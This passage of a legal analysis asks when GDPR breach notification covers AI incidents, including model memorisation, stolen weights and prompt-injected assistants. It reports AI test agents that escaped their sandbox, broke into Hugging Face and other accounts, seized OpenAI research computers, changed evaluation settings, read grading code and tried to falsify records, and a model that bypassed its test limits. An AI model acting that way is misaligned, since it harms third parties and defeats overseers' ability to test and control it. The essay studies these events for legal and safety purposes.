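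In December 2024 the EDPB took a different view, in response to questions from Ireland's authority. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it by asking the model questions, even by accident. The authority must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model made to imitate one person's voice from recordings can't pass this test.

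The dispute is partly about how much effort extraction takes. The HmbBfDI cites a 2023 study by Nasr and colleagues in which the queries for an attack cost only 200 dollars. It objects that this figure leaves out the researchers' time and expertise, and the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of training data to prove they were genuine. It adds that such attacks may be illegal in Germany. But a stalker who gets a phone number out of a chatbot can check it by calling, without access to the training data.

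The EDPB has the better argument. It points out that encoded information can still relate to a person. The HmbBfDI is right that the model has no entry for Mia Müller, but if an ordinary question reliably produces her address, how the model stores it makes little difference to her.

Two courts considered a similar question in copyright cases in November 2025. A Munich court held that OpenAI's model had memorised nine song lyrics, which the chatbot reproduced in response to simple prompts, according to *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which isn't an exact copy of a song either. A week earlier, the English High Court had found that an image model made by Stability AI did not store the works it had learned from. The firm finds the Munich ruling unconvincing and expects the EU's Court of Justice to settle the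 matter.

The Munich case makes extraction look easier than the HmbBfDI suggested, though a hit song appears in the training data far more often than most people's phone numbers do. The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position, arguing that the only personal data a model contains are the few items it memorised because they occurred so often.

Hamburg's commissioner seems to have given up the 2024 view. Two people who attended a hearing in Cologne on 22 May 2025 about Meta's plans to train AI on users' posts told Pesch that the commissioner abandoned it there. The official minutes record that the commissioner spoke but not what was said. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, was still collecting opinions on the subject that August, according to its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*.

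### When a chatbot repeats something private

Even the HmbBfDI accepted that a chatbot's answers can contain personal data, so the dispute over whether models store personal data doesn't settle whether such an answer is a breach.

Suppose a developer trains its model on users' conversations, and the chatbot later repeats one user's account of a divorce to another user. For the first user, this is little different from the ChatGPT leak of March 2023, which OpenAI reported to Ireland's data-protection authority, even though that leak came from a temporary store rather than from the model itself. Developers also install filters to stop models from repeating training data, so one could say that a safeguard has failed.

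On the other hand, nobody broke in and nothing malfunctioned. The developer chose to train on the conversations and release the model, knowing that it might reproduce some of the text. That choice may have been unlawful, for instance because the developer had no legal basis for using the conversations or did not build in enough protection, but neither failing is necessarily a breach of security. In addition, much of what models memorise comes from public websites, where anyone could already read it.

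The argument for notification seems stronger when the text was private or someone deliberately bypassed the filters, and weaker when the text was a business address from a public website. No authority or court appears to have ruled on this.

If such leaks count as breaches, extraction research could start the 72-hour notification period, because a study that contains a real person's private details would be clear evidence from an outsider. The developer would then have to work out whose details they were, perhaps from only a first name and a phone number.

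### Are stolen model weights a notifiable breach?

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model and nothing else. If the HmbBfDI's 2024 paper is right, the intruder has stolen a trade secret but no personal data, and the developer doesn't have to notify a privacy regulator. Under the EDPB's opinion, whether this is a personal-data breach depends on what the model has memorised and how easily the intruder could extract it.

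The opinion is about anonymity rather than breaches, but parts of it apply to model theft. The EDPB tells authorities to consider direct access to a model and the possibility of its unintended disclosure. It also accepts that a model only employees can use may need less testing than a public one. Theft removes that limit on access, so a model that was anonymous inside the company might not be once a skilled attacker has it.

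The developer's filters may not help either, because a thief can run the stolen model without them and question it for months without the developer noticing. The EDPB notes that some measures make it harder to get personal data by asking a model questions, but don't stop someone with direct access from extracting it.

This gives a fairly good argument for notification. The thief has bad intentions, may be able to recover data that the filters hid, and can't be trusted to delete anything. The company can avoid notifying only if it can show that a risk to people is unlikely, which is difficult if it doesn't know what its model has memorised.

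The best reply is that someone who steals an advanced model wants the model rather than the personal data in it. Searching billions of parameters for strangers' addresses is slow, and that information is often for sale or already public. If VISCHER is right that a model memorises only what it has seen very often, most of the personal data in it will concern well-known people. A developer could then record the theft in its internal register and reasonably decide not to notify.

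That reply is probably good enough for a model trained only on public text, but it is much less convincing for one trained on medical records or private conversations.

A developer also has a strong reason not to notify even when it should. By reporting the theft as a personal-data breach, it would concede that its model contains personal data. Regulators could then ask what legal basis it has for keeping that data, and people could demand that it erase their data from the model, which may be technically very difficult. If the developer had always described its model as anonymous, it would also be contradicting itself.

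A notification of stolen model weights would also look odd, because the law requires the approximate number of people affected where possible, and a developer that has trained a model on much of the internet could hardly estimate it. No authority or court appears to have ruled on whether the theft of weights is a notifiable breach.

### Assistants that an attacker turns against the user

Many AI assistants can read a user's email and documents and act on them. A model may fail to distinguish the user's instructions from instructions someone else has hidden in a document. An attacker can exploit this by sending the user a message with hidden instructions to pass on private files.

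If the assistant follows the attacker's instructions, the case for notification is very strong. The files contain personal data, a stranger has received them without the user's or the company's agreement, and the attacker deliberately defeated the system's security.

An assistant can cause a breach even when it uses only the access its user gave it, just as an employee can. If an employee falls for a fraudulent email and sends the payroll file to a criminal, the employer has suffered a breach, even though the employee was allowed to open the file.

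When a person uses a chatbot company's assistant at home, the company usually has to notify the authority of a breach. When an employer provides the assistant and it leaks customer files, the employer has to notify the authority, and the developer usually only has to tell the employer.

Such leaks may be hard to notice. The security company Check Point demonstrated a flaw in ChatGPT that could let user data leave the chatbot without anything showing in the conversation, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Check Point reported the flaw privately to OpenAI, which fixed it on 20 February 2026. There was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

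OpenAI was the controller for individual ChatGPT users and probably a processor for business customers. It probably had nothing to notify, because the EDPB accepts that a flaw nobody has exploited may not be a notifiable breach. That conclusion depends on whether OpenAI's logs were good enough to show exploitation, since users could not have seen a leak and complained about it. The SANS Internet Storm Center mentions Check Point's report to OpenAI but no report to a regulator.

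No authority or court appears to have ruled on a leak caused by hidden instructions. Such a leak fits the existing definition of a personal-data breach better than any other AI-specific failure, so a regulator would need little new legal reasoning to treat it as one.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such tasks. It had also tried to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in a piece of software, used it to get online, and targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, as a likely source of the test's answers. They broke in and took test solutions from its main database.

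Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the campaign lasted about four and a half days and involved some 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

The public accounts leave it unclear whether the agents reached personal data in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials used by its services. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. The news site The Record noted that OpenAI did not initially say what data its agents had accessed.

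There is better evidence that OpenAI's agents reached personal data earlier. They had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). An account normally contains at least a name or an email address, so taking over a person's account almost certainly gives access to personal data.

Besides Hugging Face, the agents compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, according to a Reuters report cited by Boero (2026) in *Incroyable, Hugging Face n'était pas la seule victime de l'agent IA d'OpenAI*. OpenAI reported that the models used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. Reading an account's contents is enough for a breach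 if they include someone's personal data.

### Did anyone notify an authority?

It isn't known whether anyone notified a data-protection authority about these intrusions. Hugging Face said it had reported the July incident to law enforcement and would contact affected parties "as required", but it did not mention a privacy regulator.

That omission is a little surprising, because Hugging Face mentioned data-protection authorities after an earlier breach. In 2024 someone gained access to Spaces, the part of its site where users share AI apps, and may have obtained some of the passwords and keys stored there. The company reported that incident to the police and to data-protection authorities (TechRadar, *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*; Gülen, 2024, *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*). In July 2026 it may have notified an authority without saying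 so, or it may have concluded that the datasets contained no personal data.

The best argument that Hugging Face had to notify is that it could not yet rule out a risk to people when it published its announcement. It didn't know who the intruder was, and the intruder had stolen credentials and spent days inside its systems. The company used AI to analyse the attack and says this took hours instead of the usual days, so the 72-hour limit should have been less of an obstacle.

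The case against became stronger once OpenAI came forward. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the agents were only trying to get the answers to their test, and it was helping Hugging Face investigate. Hugging Face might therefore have treated OpenAI as a trustworthy recipient of any personal data the agents took. But the agents had also used outside accounts and public text-sharing websites, so the data may not have stayed with OpenAI.

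### Why the duty doesn't normally fall on the agent's developer

Article 33 requires the controller of the data to report a breach. Hugging Face is the controller of its users' data because it, not OpenAI, decides why and how to process that data. The same rule applies when a human hacker breaks in: the company that lost the data, not the hacker, must report the breach. The company whose systems the agents entered also knows best which of its files contain personal data and whom they concern.

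One could still argue that OpenAI had a duty of its own. The intrusion began with a failure of OpenAI's security, and the GDPR's definition of a breach isn't expressly limited to the security of the company that holds the data. If the agents brought people's details back to OpenAI's servers, OpenAI may also have become the controller of that copy.

This argument goes too far in most cases. A company that receives data it shouldn't have may be processing it unlawfully, but that doesn't make the company responsible for reporting someone else's breach. It would have a duty to notify if its copy of the data then leaked from its systems, for instance because an agent put it in a stranger's storage account. OpenAI would also normally be responsible when its agents expose its own users' data, as they did when they posted ChatGPT users' images online.

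No data-protection authority or court appears to have decided who must notify when an AI agent breaks into another company. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of security incidents in their tests, but the office enforces the EU's AI law, not the GDPR.

A company can't report an intrusion it doesn't know about. OpenAI says it is telling the owners of the affected services directly, which could start their 72-hour reporting deadline. But Article 33 doesn't require a developer to warn a company its agents have broken into, unless the developer is that company's processor. If the developer doesn't tell the company and the company never notices the intrusion, the deadline doesn't start for anyone.

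## Which AI incidents can breach notification not reach?

The GDPR requires a developer to report an incident only if the incident involved personal data, a breach of security affected that data, a risk to people is not unlikely, and the GDPR covers the company's use of the data. If any of these conditions is not met, the GDPR does not require a report, however dangerous the incident was and however much the developer knows about it.

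### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its AI from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

The public learned of the OpenAI hack in July 2024 from The New York Times, which relied on two people familiar with the incident. OpenAI's executives had told employees at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the Times article. They also informed the board of directors, according to another reprint, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They did not tell the FBI or any other law-enforcement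 agency.

The executives decided not to make the incident public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also thought that national security was not at stake, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to a foreign state.

Some employees were more worried. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing future AI from causing serious harm, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He says he was fired for leaking other information, and the company says his security concerns played no part in the firing. Its spokesperson disputed many of his later claims about OpenAI's work, but the article quotes no denial of the intrusion.

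That same April, the Italian and Irish data-protection authorities were both asking OpenAI about the ChatGPT leak. No regulator is reported to have asked about the stolen designs, which would probably have been more useful to a rival company or a foreign government than the leaked chat titles.

### Could employees' data have triggered a duty?

The executives' reason covers customers and partners but not the employees who wrote in the forum. The employees' names and messages were also personal data, and a stranger had read at least some of them.

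The GDPR probably didn't apply, though. Under Article 3, it covers processing in the context of a company's establishment in the EU. It also covers a company without one if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary only on 24 March 2023. It already offered ChatGPT to Europeans, but a forum where engineers in San Francisco discuss their work isn't part of that offer. The GDPR might have applied if an engineer had pasted a European user's complaint into the forum, but the executives said the hacker had taken no customer information.

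California's law protects employees, but only if the stolen data include one of its listed details, such as a Social Security number. The state has since added online login details to the list, so a username and password in a forum message could have triggered the law, but a name next to an opinion about model design would not have.

OpenAI's silence was therefore probably lawful under both laws. The same intrusion today would be a harder case, because the GDPR would apply if any staff of the Irish subsidiary had posted in the forum. OpenAI would then have to decide whether the breach was unlikely to put those people at risk. It could argue that technical messages reveal little about their authors, but a hacker who knows who works on what can write a convincing fraudulent email.

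### Agents on OpenAI's own research computers

On 19 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator access to a cluster of the company's own research computers. The agents were part of the same programme of hacking tests as those that had broken into Hugging Face a week earlier.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that these included credentials from the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The tool had raised an alert more than two and a half hours before the agents read the secrets, and staff began stopping the tests about three hours after the agents read them.

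The agents also interfered with the tests. According to a later OpenAI account, quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, five of them built on other agents' work to run commands on the research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

This matters for safety because OpenAI uses such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release. If a model can change the settings or read the grading code, it may score well only because of that access. For the same reason, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities would not be reliable evidence that the model lacks them. The practical damage may have been small, since OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records during the wider incident changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on.

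None of this has to involve personal data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the events did not affect customer data. The closest the published timeline comes to personal data is on 13 July, when agents obtained a full list of the users and groups on an internal software store. The list may contain employees' names, or mostly labels for automated accounts. Even if it names employees, a list of usernames seldom puts anyone at risk, so OpenAI might well only have to record the incident in its internal register.

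Hugging Face announced the break-in to its own systems, but the events of 19 July had no outside victim to announce them. The public knows about them because OpenAI chose to include them in its report. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped it confirm its account of the incident. But it invited the independent reviewers, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR (2026) describes the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure as outside its main focus.

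### Models that Europeans never use

The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was for a small number of OpenAI's own researchers, and the company did not intend to release it. The agents that took over the research cluster on 19 July ran on a different model, which OpenAI did not intend to release either.

The GDPR can apply to a model that a company in California uses only internally, because the law's reach depends on whose data the company processes and why, not on where it sells the model. If researchers train an internal model on the conversations of ChatGPT users in Spain and those conversations leak, OpenAI probably has to notify. The 53 user images that its agents posted online came from research and training, so the research side of the company does hold user data.

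But many failures of an internal model don't involve Europeans' personal data. If a model under test in San Francisco switches off its own monitoring and no European's data is involved, no EU data-protection authority has grounds to open a case. This gap is likely to matter more as companies keep their most capable models internal for longer before releasing them.

### When a model fails but security holds

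Suppose a user in the EU tells a chatbot about a heart condition and asks how much of a drug to take, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The conversation contains health data, and the advice could kill the user, a worse harm than a leaked email address is likely to cause. But the company has no breach to notify, because the data went only where the user sent them.

The same applies when a developer releases a model with a flaw in its training. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it had accidentally broken one of its own safety rules. The rule is to avoid penalising a model during training for bad reasoning in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This protects OpenAI's monitoring of the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, because a model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to cheat without writing it down.

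OpenAI found that it had mistakenly graded a limited amount of this reasoning, including in models it had already released. It fixed the fault and reported no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor, according to CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, a repost of OpenAI's announcement.

Other developers could learn a lot from a mistake like this, since they may use similar training methods. But nobody stole, lost or exposed any personal data, so the GDPR did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing it. A company that found clear evidence of damage would have had a stronger reason to keep quiet, and the GDPR still would not have required it to disclose the mistake.

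### Near misses

Until July 2024, ChatGPT's app for Mac computers stored conversations without encryption, which could have let other software on the same computer read them. OpenAI then patched the app to encrypt them (Fortune, 2024). If nobody exploited the flaw, it may not have been a notifiable breach.

A friendly intruder can produce a near miss too. In October 2026, red teamers, who attack systems to test them, got into Anthropic's internal messaging service, Slack. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) called it the scariest hack of the week and said the red teamers had used flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI's intruder had entered the same sort of system in 2023. If Anthropic had authorised the test, there may have been no breach. If the red teamers were uninvited but trustworthy, Anthropic might reasonably decide that they posed no risk to anyone. In either case, Anthropic may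 not have to tell a regulator that outsiders could get into its internal messages.

Some near misses involve no personal data. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a research model had worked around the limits of its test environment to post its results to a public code project it had been told to leave alone. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 21, 2026* (2026), a newsletter, reports that OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and restored access under monitoring.

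The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show how useful such warnings can be. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy activity by agents knocked out the internal server that hosted the board. Security staff rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access again, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Forlini reports.

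OpenAI treated the outage as a security incident. Its staff removed exposed credentials and blocked a known way of gaining higher access rights, but the company had no obvious personal-data breach to report. Agents had already misused Hugging Face accounts in May, though OpenAI seems not to have known that yet.

A legal duty to report near misses might not have helped much either. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand how significant it was. Their report would probably have described unusual activity on an overloaded server and the access they had blocked, but not agents working together. To write a more useful report, they would have needed to hear from the team that saw the agent in May.

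### Why a list of names counts and a failed safety test doesn't

An AI developer's Dublin office might have two incidents. In one, someone in human resources emails the names and sick days of thirty colleagues to the wrong supplier. In the other, a team discovers that a model due for release will explain how to make a nerve agent if the user asks twice.

The company must record the email in its breach register. It may also have to notify Ireland's data protection authority by Thursday, because sick days are health data, unless it can show that a risk is unlikely, for example because the supplier is trustworthy. The GDPR doesn't require the company to record or report the test result.

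This is because seriousness under the GDPR depends on the likely harm to the people whose data are involved. The sick-day list contains data about thirty people, while the nerve-agent test involves nobody's data. The test's potential victims are whoever is nearby if someone uses the instructions, and the assessment would not count them however many there were.

Breach notification law isn't meant to be an incident-reporting system for AI, so it would be unfair to call this a defect. Similarly, hospitals don't report a faulty scanner to a privacy regulator, because medical-device law covers that. Whether newer AI laws provide such a reporting system is a separate question.

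### Personal data are nearly everywhere

A good reply to much of this is that personal data is defined so broadly that an intruder can hardly enter a developer's systems without finding some. Source code changes are recorded with engineers' names and email addresses, logs show which employee or customer did what, and internal messages have authors. Research datasets may contain users' conversations or pictures, and a stolen model may have memorised personal data too. On this view, a company that suffers a serious theft of code or research will usually have a personal-data breach as well.

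The reply is right about intrusions and probably closes a fair part of the gap there. When an attacker spends days in a company's network, the company has a strong reason to investigate what personal data were exposed. If it can't find out, it will struggle to show that a risk is unlikely.

The company may still not have to notify anyone. Many AI researchers already put their names and work email addresses on published papers, so a thief who finds the same details in source code learns little. The company could judge that the breach is unlikely to put the researchers at risk, record it in its register and tell nobody outside. It makes that judgement itself, and it may prefer not to draw attention to the theft of its most valuable code.

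The reply makes almost no difference for incidents without a breach of security. The conversation about the heart drug contains a lot of personal data, but the company still has no breach to notify.

| Incident | Main reason the duty misses it | Could stray personal data change that? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of design details from OpenAI's forum, 2023 | The designs were not personal data, and the staff's data probably had no link to the EU | Yes, if it happened today and staff in the EU had posted there |
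| Agents on OpenAI's research computers, July 2026 | OpenAI says no customer data were affected | Possibly, if the list of users named employees and put them at risk |
| Accidental grading of models' reasoning, 2026 | No breach of security | No |
| Unencrypted conversations in the Mac app, 2024 | No known access by an outsider | Only if someone had read the conversations |
| Research model that posted its results online, 2026 | No sign of personal data | Only if the results had included some |
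| Dangerous medical advice (invented example) | No breach of security | No, although the conversation contains health data |

Even a company that notifies might say very little about safety. If the 2023 intrusion happened today, OpenAI could write that a hacker had read an internal forum, that the forum contained the names and messages of a certain number of employees, that those employees might receive fraudulent emails, and that staff had cut off the hacker's access. That would cover the minimum contents in Article 33. An official reading it would not learn which designs the hacker had taken or what a competitor could do with them.

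A notification about the events of 19 July could be just as uninformative. It would have to describe how the breach happened, so an honest one should mention that AI agents were responsible. But its figures would cover the employees on the list of users, and it could leave out the grading code.

The authority could ask for more. After the ChatGPT leak, regulators in Italy and South Korea went on to ask about training data and children's access, so a short notification can lead to a much wider inquiry. But officials need a reason to ask, and they are unlikely to guess from a line about usernames that a model has interfered with its own safety test.

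Investigators of an AI incident need different material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what a report should contain and what developers should keep in case investigators ask for it later. METR and Redwood Research used about 1,300 transcripts of the July agents at work, including their reasoning, to determine why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer, not to steal its answers, as OpenAI's first account had described. A count of affected people would not have shown this motive.

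## Who gets to see what is notified?

OpenAI reported the ChatGPT leak to Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 23 March 2023. The public seems to have learned of that report 21 months later, and only because Italy fined OpenAI for not sending one there too.

This secrecy is normal. The GDPR doesn't require an authority to publish the notifications it receives.

### What the Irish authority does with a notification

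A company's data protection officer usually submits the notification. Officials then assess the risk to the people affected and may contact the company about reducing it. According to the Data Protection Commission, 55% of the breaches reported to it in 2025 carried low or no identifiable risk. It had finished assessing 85% of that year's notifications by the end of the year.

A few notifications lead to a formal inquiry and a published decision. The commission issued ten final decisions in 2025, and two of them dealt with breaches that an organisation had notified. One was about the Dublin education board, whose web server had held malware and the data of about 13,000 student grant applicants. The board long refused the commission's request to tell the applicants, and did not write to them until more than two years after discovering the breach. The other was about the University of Limerick,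 which had notified twelve breaches between November 2018 and January 2020.

Both decisions name the organisation and explain what went wrong. At Limerick, for instance, some intruders set up rules that diverted staff emails containing certain keywords. But the Limerick decision came almost six years after the last notification, and the Dublin one took even longer. ChatGPT is only four years old, so after a similar delay, a decision about an AI developer's breach would be mostly of historical interest.

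The commission can also withhold the name of a company it has identified. In September 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that an unnamed company was selling precise location data from people's phones. The commission identified the company and got it to suspend processing Irish users' location data. Its annual report describes the case without naming the company.

### Secrecy and freedom of information

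Article 54 of the GDPR binds a data-protection authority's staff to professional secrecy about confidential information they receive in their work, even after they leave. In Ireland, the Data Protection Act 2018 also prohibits the Data Protection Commission's staff from disclosing such information unless the law or the commission allows it.

Ireland's Freedom of Information Act 2014 covers the commission only for records about its general administration. A journalist can ask what the commission spent on travel, but has no right under the act to see OpenAI's notification. Freedom-of-information laws differ between countries, so the same document might be easier to get from another authority.

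There are good reasons for some secrecy. A company may have to notify before it has fixed the flaw, and publishing the notification could show other attackers how to get in. Early notifications also contain guesses that turn out to be wrong, and companies would probably include fewer guesses if they expected them to be published. These reasons become much weaker once the company has fixed the flaw and finished investigating.

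The secrecy rules bind officials rather than the company. OpenAI could publish its 2023 notification itself, with users' details removed.

### What authorities tell one another

It is unclear whether Ireland passed OpenAI's notification on to Italy's Garante, as OpenAI said it had expected. In its decision, the Garante summarises what OpenAI told it in May 2023 about the breach. The summary includes the blog post and the emails to users, but not the notification to Ireland. The notification first appears in the defence that OpenAI filed in March 2024, after the Garante had charged it. The Garante may have learned of the notification only then, or it may have already known and considered it irrelevant.

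When a company has a lead authority, Article 60 requires that authority and the others concerned to exchange all relevant information. Article 61 lets one authority ask another for help. Neither article expressly requires an authority to forward every notification when it arrives. OpenAI had no lead authority in March 2023, so it was relying on the Irish authority to volunteer the information.

Authorities pass cases to one another, though not always quickly. In October 2023 someone complained to the Dutch authority about OpenAI's response to a request for their personal data. The Dutch authority sent the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in April 2024, some weeks after the DPC had become OpenAI's lead authority, and the DPC wrote to OpenAI that September. The outcome is public in the DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025),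 which names OpenAI but not the complainant.

According to that record, OpenAI told the complainant that its training data have no index by person. It could search them for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about someone. One person's complaint led to a five-page public document about how OpenAI handles training data, but no comparable document is known for OpenAI's notification of a leak that affected people in several EU countries.

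### When the public learned of OpenAI's notification

OpenAI's post about the leak left out the notification to Ireland. News coverage, including Dissent's (2023) summary in *ChatGPT Suffers First Data Breach, Exposes Personal Information*, drew on that post.

No public mention of the notification is known from before 20 December 2024, when the Garante announced its decision. Someone may have told a reporter about it earlier. Silicon Republic reported that Ireland's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, was commenting publicly on the Italian ban in spring 2023.

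For those 21 months, outsiders had no way to tell whether OpenAI had obeyed Article 33. The missing information also made OpenAI look worse than it was, because people who knew only that Italy had received no notification could easily conclude that OpenAI had told no one.

### How many notifications authorities receive

The latest annual figures from Ireland and Italy cover 2025. The Italian figures come from the press summary of the Garante's *Relazione sull’attività 2025*, published in July 2026.

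| | Ireland | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications in 2025 | 6,521, of which 5,692 under the GDPR | 2,415 |
| Change from 2024 | Down 16% | Up 10% |
| Private sector | 49% of those under the GDPR | 79% |
| Public sector | 45% of those under the GDPR | 21% |
| Separate figure for AI developers | No | No |

Most of the other Irish notifications came under separate rules for telecoms companies.

The Irish authority mentions banks, insurers and telecoms companies in particular, and the Italian authority's list of organisations includes town councils, schools and energy companies. Neither gives a figure for AI developers, so readers can't tell whether those developers sent hundreds of notifications in 2025 or none.

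It is hard to give a reliable total for the EU, though the trend is clearer. Adding up the national figures would count some breaches several times, because some companies have to notify several authorities about the same leak. The lawyer John Magee, quoted by Irish Tech News, described a large increase in notifications across Europe, which makes Ireland's fall unusual.

Organisations in different countries also seem to apply the duty very differently. Italy has about eleven times as many people as Ireland but received fewer than half as many notifications under the GDPR. Per person, Ireland received roughly 25 times as many. Technology companies headquartered in Dublin can't explain much of this difference, since half of the Irish cases were misdirected letters and emails.

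Italian organisations probably leave many breaches unreported, while Irish ones probably report many that hardly matter. The Data Protection Commission says the Irish decline may be because organisations are complying better or because they are deciding that more of their breaches fall below the threshold for notification. It has begun checking whether organisations keep the internal register of breaches that the GDPR requires. These checks should show which breaches organisations recorded but didn't report, though not those they never noticed or wrote down.

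### American registers that anyone can read

Some US states publish breach notices. When a company has to warn more than 500 Californians about a breach, it must send a sample of the letter to the state's attorney general, who posts it online. Maine and Washington also publish lists of breaches. Anyone can search the states' websites for a company's name without waiting for a regulator to finish an inquiry.

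A Californian letter explains to the people affected what the company lost and what they should do, but it may include little about the cause. California's register also covers only breaches that involve the kinds of data listed in the state's law.

California's register would probably have excluded the two best-documented leaks of OpenAI users' data. The law covers a full payment card number together with any code needed to use it, but the March 2023 leak exposed only the last four digits. The data stolen from Mixpanel included no passwords.

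The GDPR thus covers more leaks, but the public can learn more from the American registers about the leaks they cover. A researcher who finds no notice from an AI developer in California can infer a little, because a serious leak of passwords or Social Security numbers there should have led to one. The researcher can infer almost nothing from the lack of a public record in Ireland.

### What the Italian inquiry revealed about OpenAI

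The Garante's decision contains facts about OpenAI that go well beyond the leak. Some concern its *data protection impact assessment*, a written analysis of the risks to people that the GDPR requires before a company starts any high-risk use of personal data. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company and its outside lawyers began the relevant paperwork on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The completed assessment is dated 19 May, the day OpenAI answered the Garante's first questions.

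OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans had discovered and started using ChatGPT. The Garante rejected this because OpenAI had made the service available to them from the first day. Whoever is right about the law, the dates show that OpenAI had no completed impact assessment for ChatGPT during its first five months. An impact assessment concerns people's data and rights, so OpenAI may still have considered other dangers, such as help with weapons.

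The decision also describes the training data. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and that it had licensed the rest from other companies or produced it itself. By "public" OpenAI meant anything openly available on the internet free of charge. Such material can include copyrighted books and personal details. The Garante attributes the figure to OpenAI and doesn't say that it checked it.

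ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023. Not long before, OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees.

Much of this would interest someone assessing the company, but none of it had to be in a breach notification. It became public because the Garante used its power to demand information and then published a long decision.

The Garante also replaced parts of that decision with the word "OMISSIS". The gaps cover parts of the account of the breach, OpenAI's early revenue in Italy, and a passage on how the company filters personal data after the first stage of training. The filtering passage might have helped an outsider judge how likely ChatGPT was to repeat private information. A trade secret may justify leaving it out, but the decision doesn't give a reason for the omission.

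### How the decision disappeared from the Garante's website

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali has since replaced the decision on its website with a short notice explaining that it has "temporarily removed" the text following the Court of Rome's judgment, published on 18 March 2026.

The Cross-Border Data Forum gives a different order of events. Its article, written the day after the judgment, puts the removal between the court's suspension of the fine in March 2025 and the annulment. Both accounts could be right if the Garante took the decision down in 2025 and updated the notice a year later. That seems more likely than a removal within a day of the judgment, but the notice doesn't mention the suspension, so the exact date is uncertain.

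The suspension doesn't appear to have required the removal. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) describes the suspension as covering the fine and the new information campaign, so Italians lost the campaign as a source of information too.

The court did not find that any of the facts in the annulled decision were wrong, so the Garante could have kept the text online with a warning at the top. It is reasonable not to leave the decision up as if it were still in force, but the warning would have made its status clear.

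Copies of the decision survive, including one on Diritto Bancario, an Italian website about banking law. Chiara, a legal scholar at the University of Bologna, has also published an account in English (2025). Its first footnote cites the decision by its number on the Garante's website, where readers can now find only the notice under that number.

### What a notification is worth to a regulator and to the public

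Unlike the public, a regulator that receives a notification can demand logs and internal documents, order the company to warn its users, and compare the incident with others that never became public. A company that expects this scrutiny has a reason to investigate properly, so even a secret notification can make its users safer.

A secret notification does very little to help outsiders judge how risky an AI developer is. A safety researcher or a hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know how often the developer has had breaches, what caused them and how long it took to notice them. The Irish authority may have this information about several of the largest developers, but outsiders can't see it.

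An authority could publish more without exposing anyone's data. It could count breaches at AI developers as a separate category and, a year or so later, describe their causes without naming the companies. The category would be small, so readers might guess which company had which breach, and professional secrecy could limit how much detail the authority gives.

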